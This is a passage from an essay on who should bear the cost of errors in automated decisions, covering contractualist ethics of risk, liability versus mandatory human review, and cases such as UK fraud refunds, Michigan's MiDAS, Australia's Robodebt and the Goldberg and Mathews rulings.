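Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise do nothing, so about 1,000 children would die. Beforehand, the second vaccine is plausibly the better bet for every child, and Frick would allow it. If doctors could name the 1,000 in advance, those children would have a decisive complaint against its use. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, finds this priority for identified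 lives troubling and recommends an amended ex post view.

Software errors differ in whether the people they might harm can be identified in advance. A typing mistake may affect anyone, but a landlord who knows that the software misreads dismissed eviction cases also knows that applicants with such cases are at risk.

Reviewing the landlord's 10,000 rejections would cut the number of uncorrected errors from 400 to 160, at a net cost to him of $500,000. Suppose he recovers this by charging 10,000 people $50 each. On the ex ante view, a rejected applicant gains $72 from review because her expected loss falls from $120 to $48, so her complaint against a rule without review is stronger than anyone's complaint about paying $50. If only 1% of rejections were wrong, she would gain $18, and her complaint would be the weaker one. When everyone faces the same odds, the ex ante view comes very close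 to adding up costs.

On the ex post view, the strongest complaint gives no reason to prefer review. The reviewer misses 160 cases, so the worst outcome is a $3,000 loss with or without review. An ex post contractualist can prefer review only by counting how many people suffer that loss. Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties of this sort, and Endörfer relies on this, but some contractualists don't accept it. Paying all 400 people $3,000 each would remove their complaints entirely, if money can make up for what they lost.

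Who pays for the review also matters. If a single owner had to pay the whole $500,000, her loss would be larger than any one applicant's, so her claim would prevail under a theory that doesn't allow the applicants' losses to be added together.

### The paralysis objection

Driving to work or frying food in a block of flats exposes strangers to a risk that they never agreed to. If people needed consent for every such risk, ordinary life would stop. Fried (2015) makes this objection to contractualists in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that some of their principles would "rule out all action" if they applied to everyday risky conduct.

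The objection about consent applies to human decisions as well. A leasing agent who reads every application also makes mistakes, and applicants haven't agreed to bear the risk of those either. Refusing to decide leaves the flat empty, which hurts whoever would have lived there. So lack of consent isn't by itself a reason to prefer a person to a program.

Defenders of a stricter standard could ignore very small risks. Endörfer suggests that the ex post view should count only foreseeable harm. When n people face the same risk, harm is foreseeable if each person's chance of being harmed is roughly 1/n or more. He treats this as near certainty that somebody will get hurt, but at exactly 1/n the chance is only about 63% if the risks are independent. The threshold exempts a single car trip but not a landlord who makes 10,000 automated rejections. A landlord who makes five a year with the same software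 would have only an 18% chance of wrongly rejecting anyone, yet thousands of such landlords would together be almost certain to do so. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends on whose conduct one groups together, and it's hard to see a principled way to choose.

Others justify such risks by reciprocal benefit. Most people accept that ambulances may run red lights, although this occasionally kills someone, because anyone might need an ambulance. This argument works when the people at risk share the benefit, and applicants do benefit from quick screening. But an applicant with a common name or a dismissed eviction case may face a much higher chance of error than others without benefiting more from the speed.

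Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that fairness in tort law should be concerned more with apportioning the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. On this view, a landlord who saves money through automation could owe part of the savings to the people it wrongly rejects. Fairness in this sense can be about money rather than the number of mistakes. Fair distribution is also not enough by itself, since a landlord could even out the errors by making more of them against people the software now treats well.

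Compensation is the most developed reply. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls off a passenger plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Banning air travel seems excessive. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit air travel if airlines take due care and the injured have a claim to compensation.

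But airlines could either give each victim $500,000 or give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Both options have the same expected value. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, a person who cares only about expected value will prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already had his dollar, and he counts this against the ex ante view. He argues that risk aversion doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large enough advance payment would still tempt a cautious person. A duty to help the injured doesn't solve it either. A duty only to drive Jeb to hospital would leave him much worse off than he needs to be, and if the duty covered everything, the ex post view would permit air travel too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

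Money can't make up for some harms, such as death, and it doesn't excuse every way of treating people. In another of his examples, someone aims a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and offers to pay for any injury. This is wrong even if the payment would be generous.

Automated refusals also make compensation harder. Jeb knows that debris hit him, but an applicant often doesn't know that the software made a mistake, and the landlord has no record of it, so neither can tell who should be compensated. Together, the replies justify driving and air travel well. They work less well for tenant screening, where the errors may be concentrated on a few people who can't identify themselves as victims.

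### What counts as consent

The risk of error would matter less if the people exposed to it had agreed to it. If a driver lets her insurer install a recorder in her car, for example, it seems reasonable to hold her to the arrangement even if the device occasionally misjudges her braking.

A signature on a rental application is weak evidence that the applicant accepted the risk of an error. It lets the landlord obtain a report, but agreeing to a check isn't the same as accepting a mistaken one. Similarly, a patient who consents to knee surgery accepts some risk of infection, but not the risk that the surgeon will operate on the wrong knee. The applicant also doesn't know how often the screening software is wrong.

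Requiring everyone's actual consent would bring back the paralysis problem, because a single farmer under a flight path could ground every plane by refusing. Contractualists avoid this by asking what people in a given position would have reason to reject, not whether each person has agreed. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham apply a related test to automated decisions, including the scoring of teachers. They ask whether the people affected could reasonably endorse the system.

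"Hypothetical consent" tests whether the terms are fair, so the name is slightly misleading, since nobody agrees to anything. The result depends on what the imagined person knows. An applicant who knows nothing about her own odds may favour quick, cheap screening. If she knows that she has a dismissed eviction case and that the software misreads those, she will object. Both standpoints are defensible, but they lead to different rules.

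People sometimes consent because they have no real alternative. A rental applicant may sign because every building she can afford screens its tenants. As Endörfer reads Scanlon, a victim's choice typically affects what others owe him only insofar as it could have made the harm more likely. If all the buildings use similar software, choosing this one didn't raise her risk, so her signature should count for little.

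Starr's figures on miners raise a similar doubt. He found that accident rates were higher where wages were higher, which seems to show that miners accepted danger in return for money. But Otway and Cohen pointed out that smaller coal mines generally paid less than larger ones and had higher accident rates. Miners at the small mines may not have known the figures, or there may have been no better job nearby. Either way, the fact that they worked there is poor evidence that they accepted the risk. Whether someone has really accepted a risk also matters legally for automated decisions, since some statutes allow them when the person explicitly consents.

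### From a wrong to a human reviewer

Even if the landlord wrongs applicants by exposing them to errors they never agreed to, it doesn't follow that a human must review the rejections. On Fletcher's view, the landlord would owe damages. He described compensation as a substitute for equal security and denied that unequal risk entitles a victim to have the activity stopped.

If the landlord wrongs people by deciding for them without asking, the natural remedy is to ask them. Endörfer quotes Peter Railton's worry that compensation could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". Tenants, or a public body acting for them, could have a say in which records the software uses and how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. Having an employee read files on the landlord's behalf doesn't give tenants a say in either.

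An ex post contractualist might oppose deploying an automated system at all if its errors could cause harm that no payment can repair. A possible example is a child protection agency wrongly separating a family. But the agency has to decide about the child somehow, and social workers make irreparable mistakes too.

The most promising route to human review is a duty of care. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer also quotes, holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. With that principle the argument could go like this:

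1. People exposed to a risk without their agreement can insist on a safer arrangement if it preserves most of the benefit.
2. Human review makes automated decisions safer for them and preserves most of the benefit.
3. No other arrangement would do this as well.
4. Therefore the decision-maker must provide human review.

The moral premise here is modest and allows everyday risks such as driving to work. Whether human review makes people safer is a factual question that depends on how often reviewers catch errors, how often they wrongly override correct decisions, and how much delay they add. The most doubtful claim is that nothing else would work as well. In the landlord's case, changing the threshold or correcting the rule sometimes did more good than adding a reviewer.

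A more direct argument for requiring human review is that it is disrespectful to let a machine alone decide about a person. But that argument applies just as much when the machine is right, so it has little to do with who bears the cost of errors.

The duty-of-care version of the argument best supports human review when a mistake affects only one file and the applicant is unlikely to discover it. Correcting a general fault in the software wouldn't help her, and she wouldn't know to claim compensation.

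## Making the decision-maker pay for errors instead of requiring review

If a landlord had to compensate every applicant he wrongly rejected, nobody would need to require him to check his software. In the example with 10,000 rejections, a review that costs him $54.80 would save him $76.80, so he would pay for it.

The landlord would also be free to choose a cheaper remedy, such as fixing the software. Suppose again that 300 of the 400 errors happen because the software counts dismissed eviction cases as evictions. If he has to pay for those errors, he has a strong reason to find and fix the fault. After that, only about 1% of his rejections would be wrong. Reviewing a rejection would then save about $20 and cost about $55, so he would skip the reviews and pay the other 100 applicants what they lost. If the law required him to review every rejection, his staff would have to read 9,700 files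 even though the reviews would cost more than they saved.

Lawyers call this rule strict liability, because the person who causes the harm pays even if he was careful. Economists and lawyers who studied accidents and pollution came up with the idea that it leads people to take the right amount of care.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on whatever arrangement was best for them together, whoever the law favoured. A rejected applicant gains $72 on average from a review that costs the landlord a net $50, so she could offer him $60 for one and both would be better off. In practice this doesn't happen. She doesn't know how often the software is wrong, and she may not know that it exists. The deal is also worth only $22 to the two of them together, and the time spent on a few emails would use that up. Coase recognised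 that bargaining is usually expensive, and that legal rules about who bears a loss then affect what people do.

Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way is to put the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. An applicant can avoid some errors by checking her records before she applies, but she can't easily tell which company will report on her. The landlord chooses the company, and the company wrote the rule about dismissed cases, so one of them should probably pay.

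In the model by Obidzinski and Oytana, who should be liable for an algorithm's errors depends on whether its users know how accurate it is. If they do, making them strictly liable works well. They check the right amount, and they pay less for a bad algorithm, so the manufacturer has a reason to make a good one. But if users trust the algorithm too much, the manufacturer can sell them a poor one at the price of a good one. In the model, it is then better to split the liability or hold the manufacturer to a minimum standard of quality.

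### How many applicants the landlord would have to pay

All this assumes the landlord pays for every error. If he pays only a fraction of the applicants he wrongs, review saves him $4.80 of his own losses plus the same fraction of the applicants' $72.

| Share of wronged applicants he pays in full | What a review saves him | What it costs him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4.80 | $54.80 |
| 5% | $8.40 | $54.80 |
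| 50% | $40.80 | $54.80 |
| 69% | about $54.80 | $54.80 |
| All | $76.80 | $54.80 |

So the landlord would review voluntarily only if about 69% of wronged applicants received full compensation. Above that level, liability has an advantage over a legal duty to review, because a landlord who only has to show that a human looked at each file may choose the $5 glance that catches 5% of errors. He would never choose the glance if he had to pay for errors, since it doesn't cover its cost until he compensates 77% of the people he wrongs, and at that rate a proper review saves him more.

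If only 5% of wronged applicants ever get paid, courts could restore the landlord's incentive to avoid errors by awarding about $42,000 to each applicant who does. A few people would then get 14 times what they lost, the other wronged applicants would get nothing, and a landlord facing such awards would fight every claim.

Much of accident law instead uses a negligence standard, which asks whether the defendant was careless. Suppose courts treated a failure to review as careless and excused any landlord who did review. A landlord who reviewed would then owe applicants nothing, which makes review more attractive to him. He would choose it once about 42% of the applicants wronged by careless landlords could expect payment. But the 160 applicants whose cases his reviewer gets wrong would get nothing, and the court would have to know enough about error rates and costs to tell whether review was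 worth doing.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1983; journal version 1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations that economists still use to choose between making people pay for harm and regulating what they do beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

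Liability has an advantage over regulation when the party creating the risk knows more about it than the regulator does. A landlord knows what an empty flat costs him and how long his staff take to read a file, so he can decide better than an official how many files they should read. But he doesn't know how many good tenants he turns away, and he may not know how the software treats a dismissed case. A regulator could find this out much more easily by testing the same software on applicants to many buildings. This is a reason to let the landlord decide how much review to do and have somebody else test the software.

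The second consideration is whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm. The landlord in the example would owe the 400 applicants $1.2 million, which a large company could manage. A screening firm that supplied the same faulty rule to 100 such landlords would owe $90 million. If it had only $5 million, it would go bankrupt, and each error would cost it about $167 on average rather than $3,000. The problem is worse with software than with clerks, because a clerk's odd interpretation of a court record affects only the files on her desk. Insurance would help if the insurer examined the software closely before setting the price.

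In tenant screening, the biggest obstacle to making the decision-maker pay for errors is that it may never be sued. The applicant usually doesn't know that the rejection was wrong, and a loss of $3,000 is too small to interest most lawyers. People with the same complaint can sue together, but only after someone discovers that they share it. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to challenge a decision, and that individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. It therefore favors mandatory audits over lawsuits.

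Review has an administrative cost for every file, while liability has one only when someone complains. But the 9,600 applicants whom the landlord was right to reject can complain too. If 1,000 people claim and each claim costs $500 to investigate, he spends $500,000, as much as the staff time and delay of reviewing all 10,000 rejections would cost.

Differences in knowledge partly favour liability and partly favour regulation here, while the chance of escaping suit clearly favours regulation. But regulation could also take the form of an accuracy standard or a ban on using dismissed eviction cases, and none of Shavell's considerations favours requiring human review over those. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) also found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators don't know enough about each party's risk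 to set the right standard, and liability is too weak when people can avoid paying.

### Disputed withdrawals from cash machines

Banks provide some evidence that making an organisation pay for errors changes how careful it is. When a customer denies making a withdrawal that appears on her statement, but the bank's computer shows that somebody used her card and code, either she or the system is wrong.

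In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson compared how the US and Britain handled these disputes up to the early 1990s. In the US, a court accepted a customer's word over that of the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

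Some American customers abused this rule, but false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson thought the rule had also encouraged banks to adopt better security, such as cameras at the machines.

British banks had less reason to find out what was going wrong. They argued that a fault in the system would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home must be the customer's fault. But bank staff who stole cards and codes also tended to withdraw the money near the victim's home. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see such patterns. In June 1992 a government minister claimed that errors affected at most two transactions a day out of three million. As litigation went on, the official figure rose to one error in 250,000 transactions, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the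 rate was one in 10,000, which would give about a quarter of customers a problem at some point in their lives.

Anderson later recalled in *Security Economics* that US banks had spent less on security than British ones, although they bore more of the losses. The economist Hal Varian suggested that this was moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. British banks could spend more and still do worse because they had less reason to care whether their security worked. Laws requiring human review could fail in the same way, since a decision-maker could employ plenty of reviewers without caring what they miss.

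The comparison covers only two countries, which differed in other ways, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing the British banks. Still, the change in the British error estimates is hard to explain if the banks had been trying to measure errors all along.

The American rule also shifted the burden of proof. If a landlord had to pay any rejected applicant who complained unless he could show the rejection was right, he would need to keep better records and understand his software. Under an ordinary liability rule, the applicant has to prove the rejection was wrong without seeing the records she needs. The same $3,000 payment would probably have very different effects under these two rules.

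### Refunds for payment fraud in the UK

A more recent British policy comes closer to a test of this approach. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from her account, perhaps by posing as her builder. The customer approves the payment, so for years many banks treated the loss as hers. The sending bank's error is letting the payment through, and the receiving bank's error is giving the criminal an account.

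Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which made the rule, reported that by the end of March 2026 victims had got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims the scheme covers.

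Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, examined the first year and found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The figures cover only scams that victims reported within six months, grouped by the date the scams happened.

The firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Before the scheme, firms that followed a voluntary code had refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most of the others had refunded 17%. Firms outside the code were more likely to make large changes afterwards. One of them told Frontier that the new rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. The firm's chief executive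 led a review, and the firm added software and a way to hold risky payments. Its losses were then about half what it had forecast.

Some of these firms introduced human review though no law required it. They set up specialist teams to contact customers about suspicious payments and try to persuade them that they were dealing with a criminal. Many also improved their software, and some began checking payments by the type of scam and the customer's circumstances instead of mainly by size. In reviewing suspicious payments, the firms acted like the landlord who reviews only his doubtful rejections, except that they now had a reason to do it.

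Frontier couldn't compare these firms with similar ones outside the scheme, because the rule applied to all of them at once. Firms with an unusually bad record in one year also tend to improve the next year whether or not the law changes, which may account for some of the pattern. Frontier concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The regulator attributed the whole fall to the policy in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

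UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputed whether fraud had fallen, because its own figures showed a 19% rise in 2025. It counts claims when firms close them, so its figures include older scams. They also include international and business payments, which the scheme doesn't cover. The two sets of figures can therefore both be right. But victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so nobody yet knows whether the scheme reduced those scams.

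Some of the fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from scams that used them rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the whole increase in international scams, and if scams that victims hadn't yet reported fell at a similar rate to the others, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive because fraud would have grown without the scheme.

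Critics predicted that customers would become careless once they expected refunds. The regulator found no sign that they had, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. However, firms told Frontier that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless.

Even with this simple procedure, only about half of victims ask for their money back, and in early 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed. Scam victims know that they lost money and roughly how. Rejected applicants often don't know whether an error harmed them or how, so a similar scheme for tenant screening would probably reach far fewer of them. UK Finance also complains that most scams start on online platforms or by phone, while only banks pay. In Calabresi's terms, the law may have put the loss on banks, which can prevent some scams cheaply, rather than on the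 party that could prevent them most cheaply.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The landlord loses a little from each wrongful rejection, and liability would make him lose more. Some decision-makers gain from their mistakes.

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a computer system, to process unemployment claims and look for fraud. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had designed it to run without human oversight. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of those cases and found that the system was wrong in 93% of those it reviewed. Psyche reports an error rate of about 85% for 40,195 findings that the software made by itself. Both rates apply to fraud findings, not to all the unemployment claims that the system handled.

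State law allowed the agency to demand the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a false finding against someone who had correctly received $1,000 could bring in $5,000. According to Psyche, the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million. Because the agency gained money from errors, its loss from an error was negative in the formula for whether a decision-maker will review. Every error a reviewer caught would have cost the agency money, on top of the reviewer's wages.

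The people Michigan's automated unemployment system accused of fraud often couldn't respond. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, so they missed the deadline for appeals. When people did appeal, the finding of fraud stood in only 8% of cases. The wider review in Michigan gave almost the same result, although appeals might be expected to contain more errors than other cases.

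The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It also re-examined findings in which staff had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the results for the first 14,454 of about 28,000 such cases. The agency upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

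That is much lower than 93%, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't conclude that they halved the error rate. Even with human involvement, the error rate could still be terrible. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when she correctly claimed benefits. An employee who accepted this method would confirm the false finding, however carefully they read the file.

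Two lawsuits led to settlements. In one, the state agreed in 2017 to reform the system. People who had lost money brought the other in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million later that year, about seven years after the suit began. It had also refunded some of the money directly. The agency's director cited the 93% error rate in *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023) and wrote that the agency was replacing the system for $78 million.

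Refunds alone would not have given the agency a reason to be careful. An organisation that keeps the money when nobody objects and returns it when somebody does risks only the cost of handling complaints. If half the victims never get their money back, the agency would have to pay the other half double what it took from them to cancel out its gain. A simpler remedy is to stop an agency from keeping the penalties it imposes, which removes the gain without anyone having to sue.

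### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 its welfare agency used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The process compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported to the agency every two weeks.

The process often spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December and then had no work until the following July. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she was unemployed and correctly reported nothing. The system would therefore count A$13,000 as unreported income. The agency would then ask her to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Staff had previously done more of this checking themselves by contacting employers, so automation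 saved the agency work partly by passing it to the people it suspected.

The government had counted on recovering this money in its budget, so it too stood to gain when someone paid a false debt. In November 2019 it accepted in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million. A class action settlement later that year added A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, or less than A$300 each before legal costs. In 2023 a royal commission described the scheme as neither fair nor legal. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

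Despite their size, these payments may be weak evidence against liability, because the officials who designed the scheme didn't expect to pay anything. A government that knew from the start that it would owe full compensation might have tested averaging on a few hundred files. But taxpayers fund the compensation, and the people who choose a system may have changed jobs by the time the government pays. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages, whereas a minister loses only if voters or colleagues blame her, which may have little to do with the size of the payment.

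Human review might have stopped both schemes, but only if the reviewers had the authority to question the method. They could then have asked whether average income proved anything and objected after a handful of cases. Checking only that the calculation followed the agency's procedure would have revealed nothing wrong.

### What the law makes decision-makers pay

Existing law is very different from the rule that would lead the landlord to review voluntarily. In most countries, a person harmed by someone else's use of software has to rely on negligence law, a contract, or a specific statute, such as one on discrimination or credit reports.

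*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) explains why people will often lose negligence claims when a decision-maker relied on AI. A claimant has to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and prevented it. But organisations buy these tools partly because they find patterns that people can't see. If a doctor can't tell whether a tool's surprising prediction is an insight or a mistake, her patient will struggle to show that she should have known. People may know that 4% of a program's answers are wrong, but not which ones. Selbst expects such errors to become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" rather than somebody's fault.

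Courts usually learn what reasonable care means as a technology becomes familiar. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and the systems keep changing. He also notes that tort law doesn't regulate some common uses of AI at all, including hiring and lending. A lender may owe a rejected borrower no duty of care, in which case proving that it was careless wouldn't help her.

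Holding the manufacturer responsible would avoid some of these difficulties. But Selbst objects that a user could then escape responsibility by "buying a fancier computer and making the manufacturer liable". Similarly, in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a user who pays nothing for errors has no reason to check.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would generally still have had to establish the fault itself. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

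The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

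The directive will help someone injured by defective medical software but will do little for a rejected applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as higher rent, and discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim. It also mainly targets manufacturers and importers, so a landlord who merely uses the software wouldn't normally have to pay. The applicant would have to look for a claim under national law or data protection law instead.

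### Errors that payment can and cannot correct

Making the decision-maker pay works best for errors like a false charge on a bank card. The customer sees the loss on her statement, a refund restores most of what she lost, and the bank can afford it. The bank also handles enough cases to learn from what it pays out. If the law makes the bank pay unless it can prove the charge was valid, requiring a human to check each transaction would add cost but probably little safety.

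Making the decision-maker pay for errors works less well when money can't repair the harm, as when an agency wrongly separates a child from her parents. The threat of a large payment may still make the agency careful, but courts have no reliable way to set the amount. If they set it too low, the agency will check too little. That is a good reason to require some precaution beforehand in these cases, and human review is one option.

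A landlord could also avoid paying for errors by making his policy vague. A rejection is wrong only if it departs from his own policy, so if he replaced "no evictions in the last five years" with "applicants we consider suitable", hardly any rejection would count as a mistake. A duty to publish specific criteria would prevent this, but it would also be a form of regulation.

Liability is hardest to apply to errors that nobody notices, because it relies on the victims to sue. Instead, an independent auditor could investigate 500 randomly chosen rejections each year, estimate how many of the 10,000 were wrong, and charge the landlord $3,000 for each error. If the true error rate were 4%, the estimate would usually fall between about 2% and 6%, so the bill would be rough but about right on average. The landlord would have the full incentive to correct his software or hire reviewers, whichever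 was cheaper. Obidzinski and Oytana mention a related proposal by Shavell for driverless cars, in which the damages would go to the state.

The auditor would still need people to investigate the 500 files, because someone has to find an error before the decision-maker can be charged for it. A wronged applicant whose file wasn't in the sample would still get neither a flat nor any money.

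## Review before or after the decision takes effect, and the cost of delay

Reviewing a decision takes time, and whether the review happens before the decision takes effect or afterwards on request largely determines who bears the loss from the delay. If a person reads a rental applicant's file before the rejection goes out, the flat stands empty for another day, at a small cost to the landlord. If the review comes afterwards, the applicant bears the loss in the meantime.

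The cost of delay is clearest with regular payments. Suppose an agency believes that a woman no longer qualifies for $1,000 a month, she disagrees, and a hearing takes six months. If the agency stops paying at once and she was right, she goes six months without payments totaling $6,000. If it keeps paying and she was wrong, it pays out $6,000 that it will probably never recover. A faster hearing makes both losses smaller, but one side has to bear the risk until the hearing happens. The US Supreme Court decided two cases in the 1970s about which side that should be, and gave different answers.

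### Welfare in 1970, disability benefits in 1976

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who lived on welfare payments. If a caseworker thought someone no longer qualified and a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped immediately. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days, but it emerged in oral argument that officials didn't keep to the limit.

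As many as three people had considered the case before the decision took effect. The Court still found the procedure unconstitutional, because the recipient couldn't speak to the official who decided or question the witnesses against her. It required the state to offer a hearing before stopping payments, in front of an impartial official who had taken no part in the original decision. The hearing could be informal, and the state didn't have to supply a lawyer.

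The deciding factor was that a welfare recipient whose payments stop may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to look for food and rent money every day also makes it harder to challenge the agency's decision. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more, and that the state probably couldn't recover payments made before a hearing to people who turned out to be ineligible. It thought the recipients' need outweighed both costs.

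Justice Black dissented. He knew of no other situation in which someone who denies owing money has to keep paying, without security, a person who could never pay it back. He also predicted that if officials couldn't easily take people off the rolls, they would investigate exhaustively before adding anyone, leaving new applicants destitute for longer. That is a good objection to any rule that moves the loss onto the decision-maker, who may pass it on to somebody else.

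In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health. The state agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him it had provisionally concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments ended that July. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that he should have had the hearing before his payments ended.

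To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

These are roughly the quantities in the earlier comparison for the landlord: the loss from an error, the error rate times the catch rate, and the cost of review.

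Eldridge lost by six votes to two. He would receive full back payment if he won his claim, so only the interim loss was at stake. The Court thought this loss was usually smaller for disabled workers than for people on welfare, because disability benefits don't depend on need. A disabled worker may have savings, a pension or a spouse with a job, and can apply for other aid if the family's income falls below subsistence. The Court also expected fewer errors in disability decisions, since they usually depend on doctors' written reports, while welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. And it worried that the cost of extra hearings, and of paying ineligible people while they waited for one, might reduce what was available for everybody else.

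This reasoning is weakest on the interim loss. Getting a decision through a hearing took more than a year, and the Court conceded that someone who really is disabled can't work in the meantime. It also had 1965 figures showing that disabled workers' families had a median income of $2,836 and median cash and other liquid assets of $940, or roughly four months of income. Back pay can't undo some losses suffered during the wait, such as the loss of a home. Justice Brennan's dissent said that a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, a creditor repossessed their furniture, and the parents and children slept in one bed.

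### How likely the claimant is to be right

Courts face the same problem whenever someone asks for an order that will hold until a trial. Richard Posner, by then a judge, wrote the comparison as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the temporary order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the person asking is in the right, Hp is the harm she suffers if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the other side if the court wrongly grants it. For benefits, P is the chance that the recipient still qualifies. An agency should keep paying until the hearing if that chance, times the harm of going without, exceeds the chance that she doesn't qualify, times the harm of overpaying her.

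In *Mathews* the two sides disagreed wildly about P, because they divided the number of reversals by different things.

| What the rate covers | Share reversed |
| --- | --- |
| Cases that people appealed after the agency had reconsidered them | 58.6% |
| All denials of benefits | 12.2% |
| All denials, leaving out reversals at the reconsideration stage | 3.3% |

The government's lowest figure ignored reversals on reconsideration because those took a median of only two months, so the interim loss was small.

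At the 12.2% rate, continuing the payments is worthwhile only if a dollar wrongly withheld does at least seven times as much harm as a dollar wrongly paid. At the 58.6% rate, it needs to do only 0.7 times as much harm. Neither rate is clearly the right one. People who went to a hearing usually turned out to be right, which favours paying them until then. But the U.S. Supreme Court predicted that if payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one, including those with hopeless cases, and P would fall towards the overall rate.

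The overall reversal rate leaves out any errors in denials that nobody appealed, so if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the true error rate was at least 12.2%. But some reversals probably didn't correct mistakes. People could submit new evidence at any stage, and officials arranged fresh medical examinations in 30% to 40% of the appealed cases, so a reversal might mean only that the evidence had improved. The Court treated the rates as relevant but not decisive, which seems fair.

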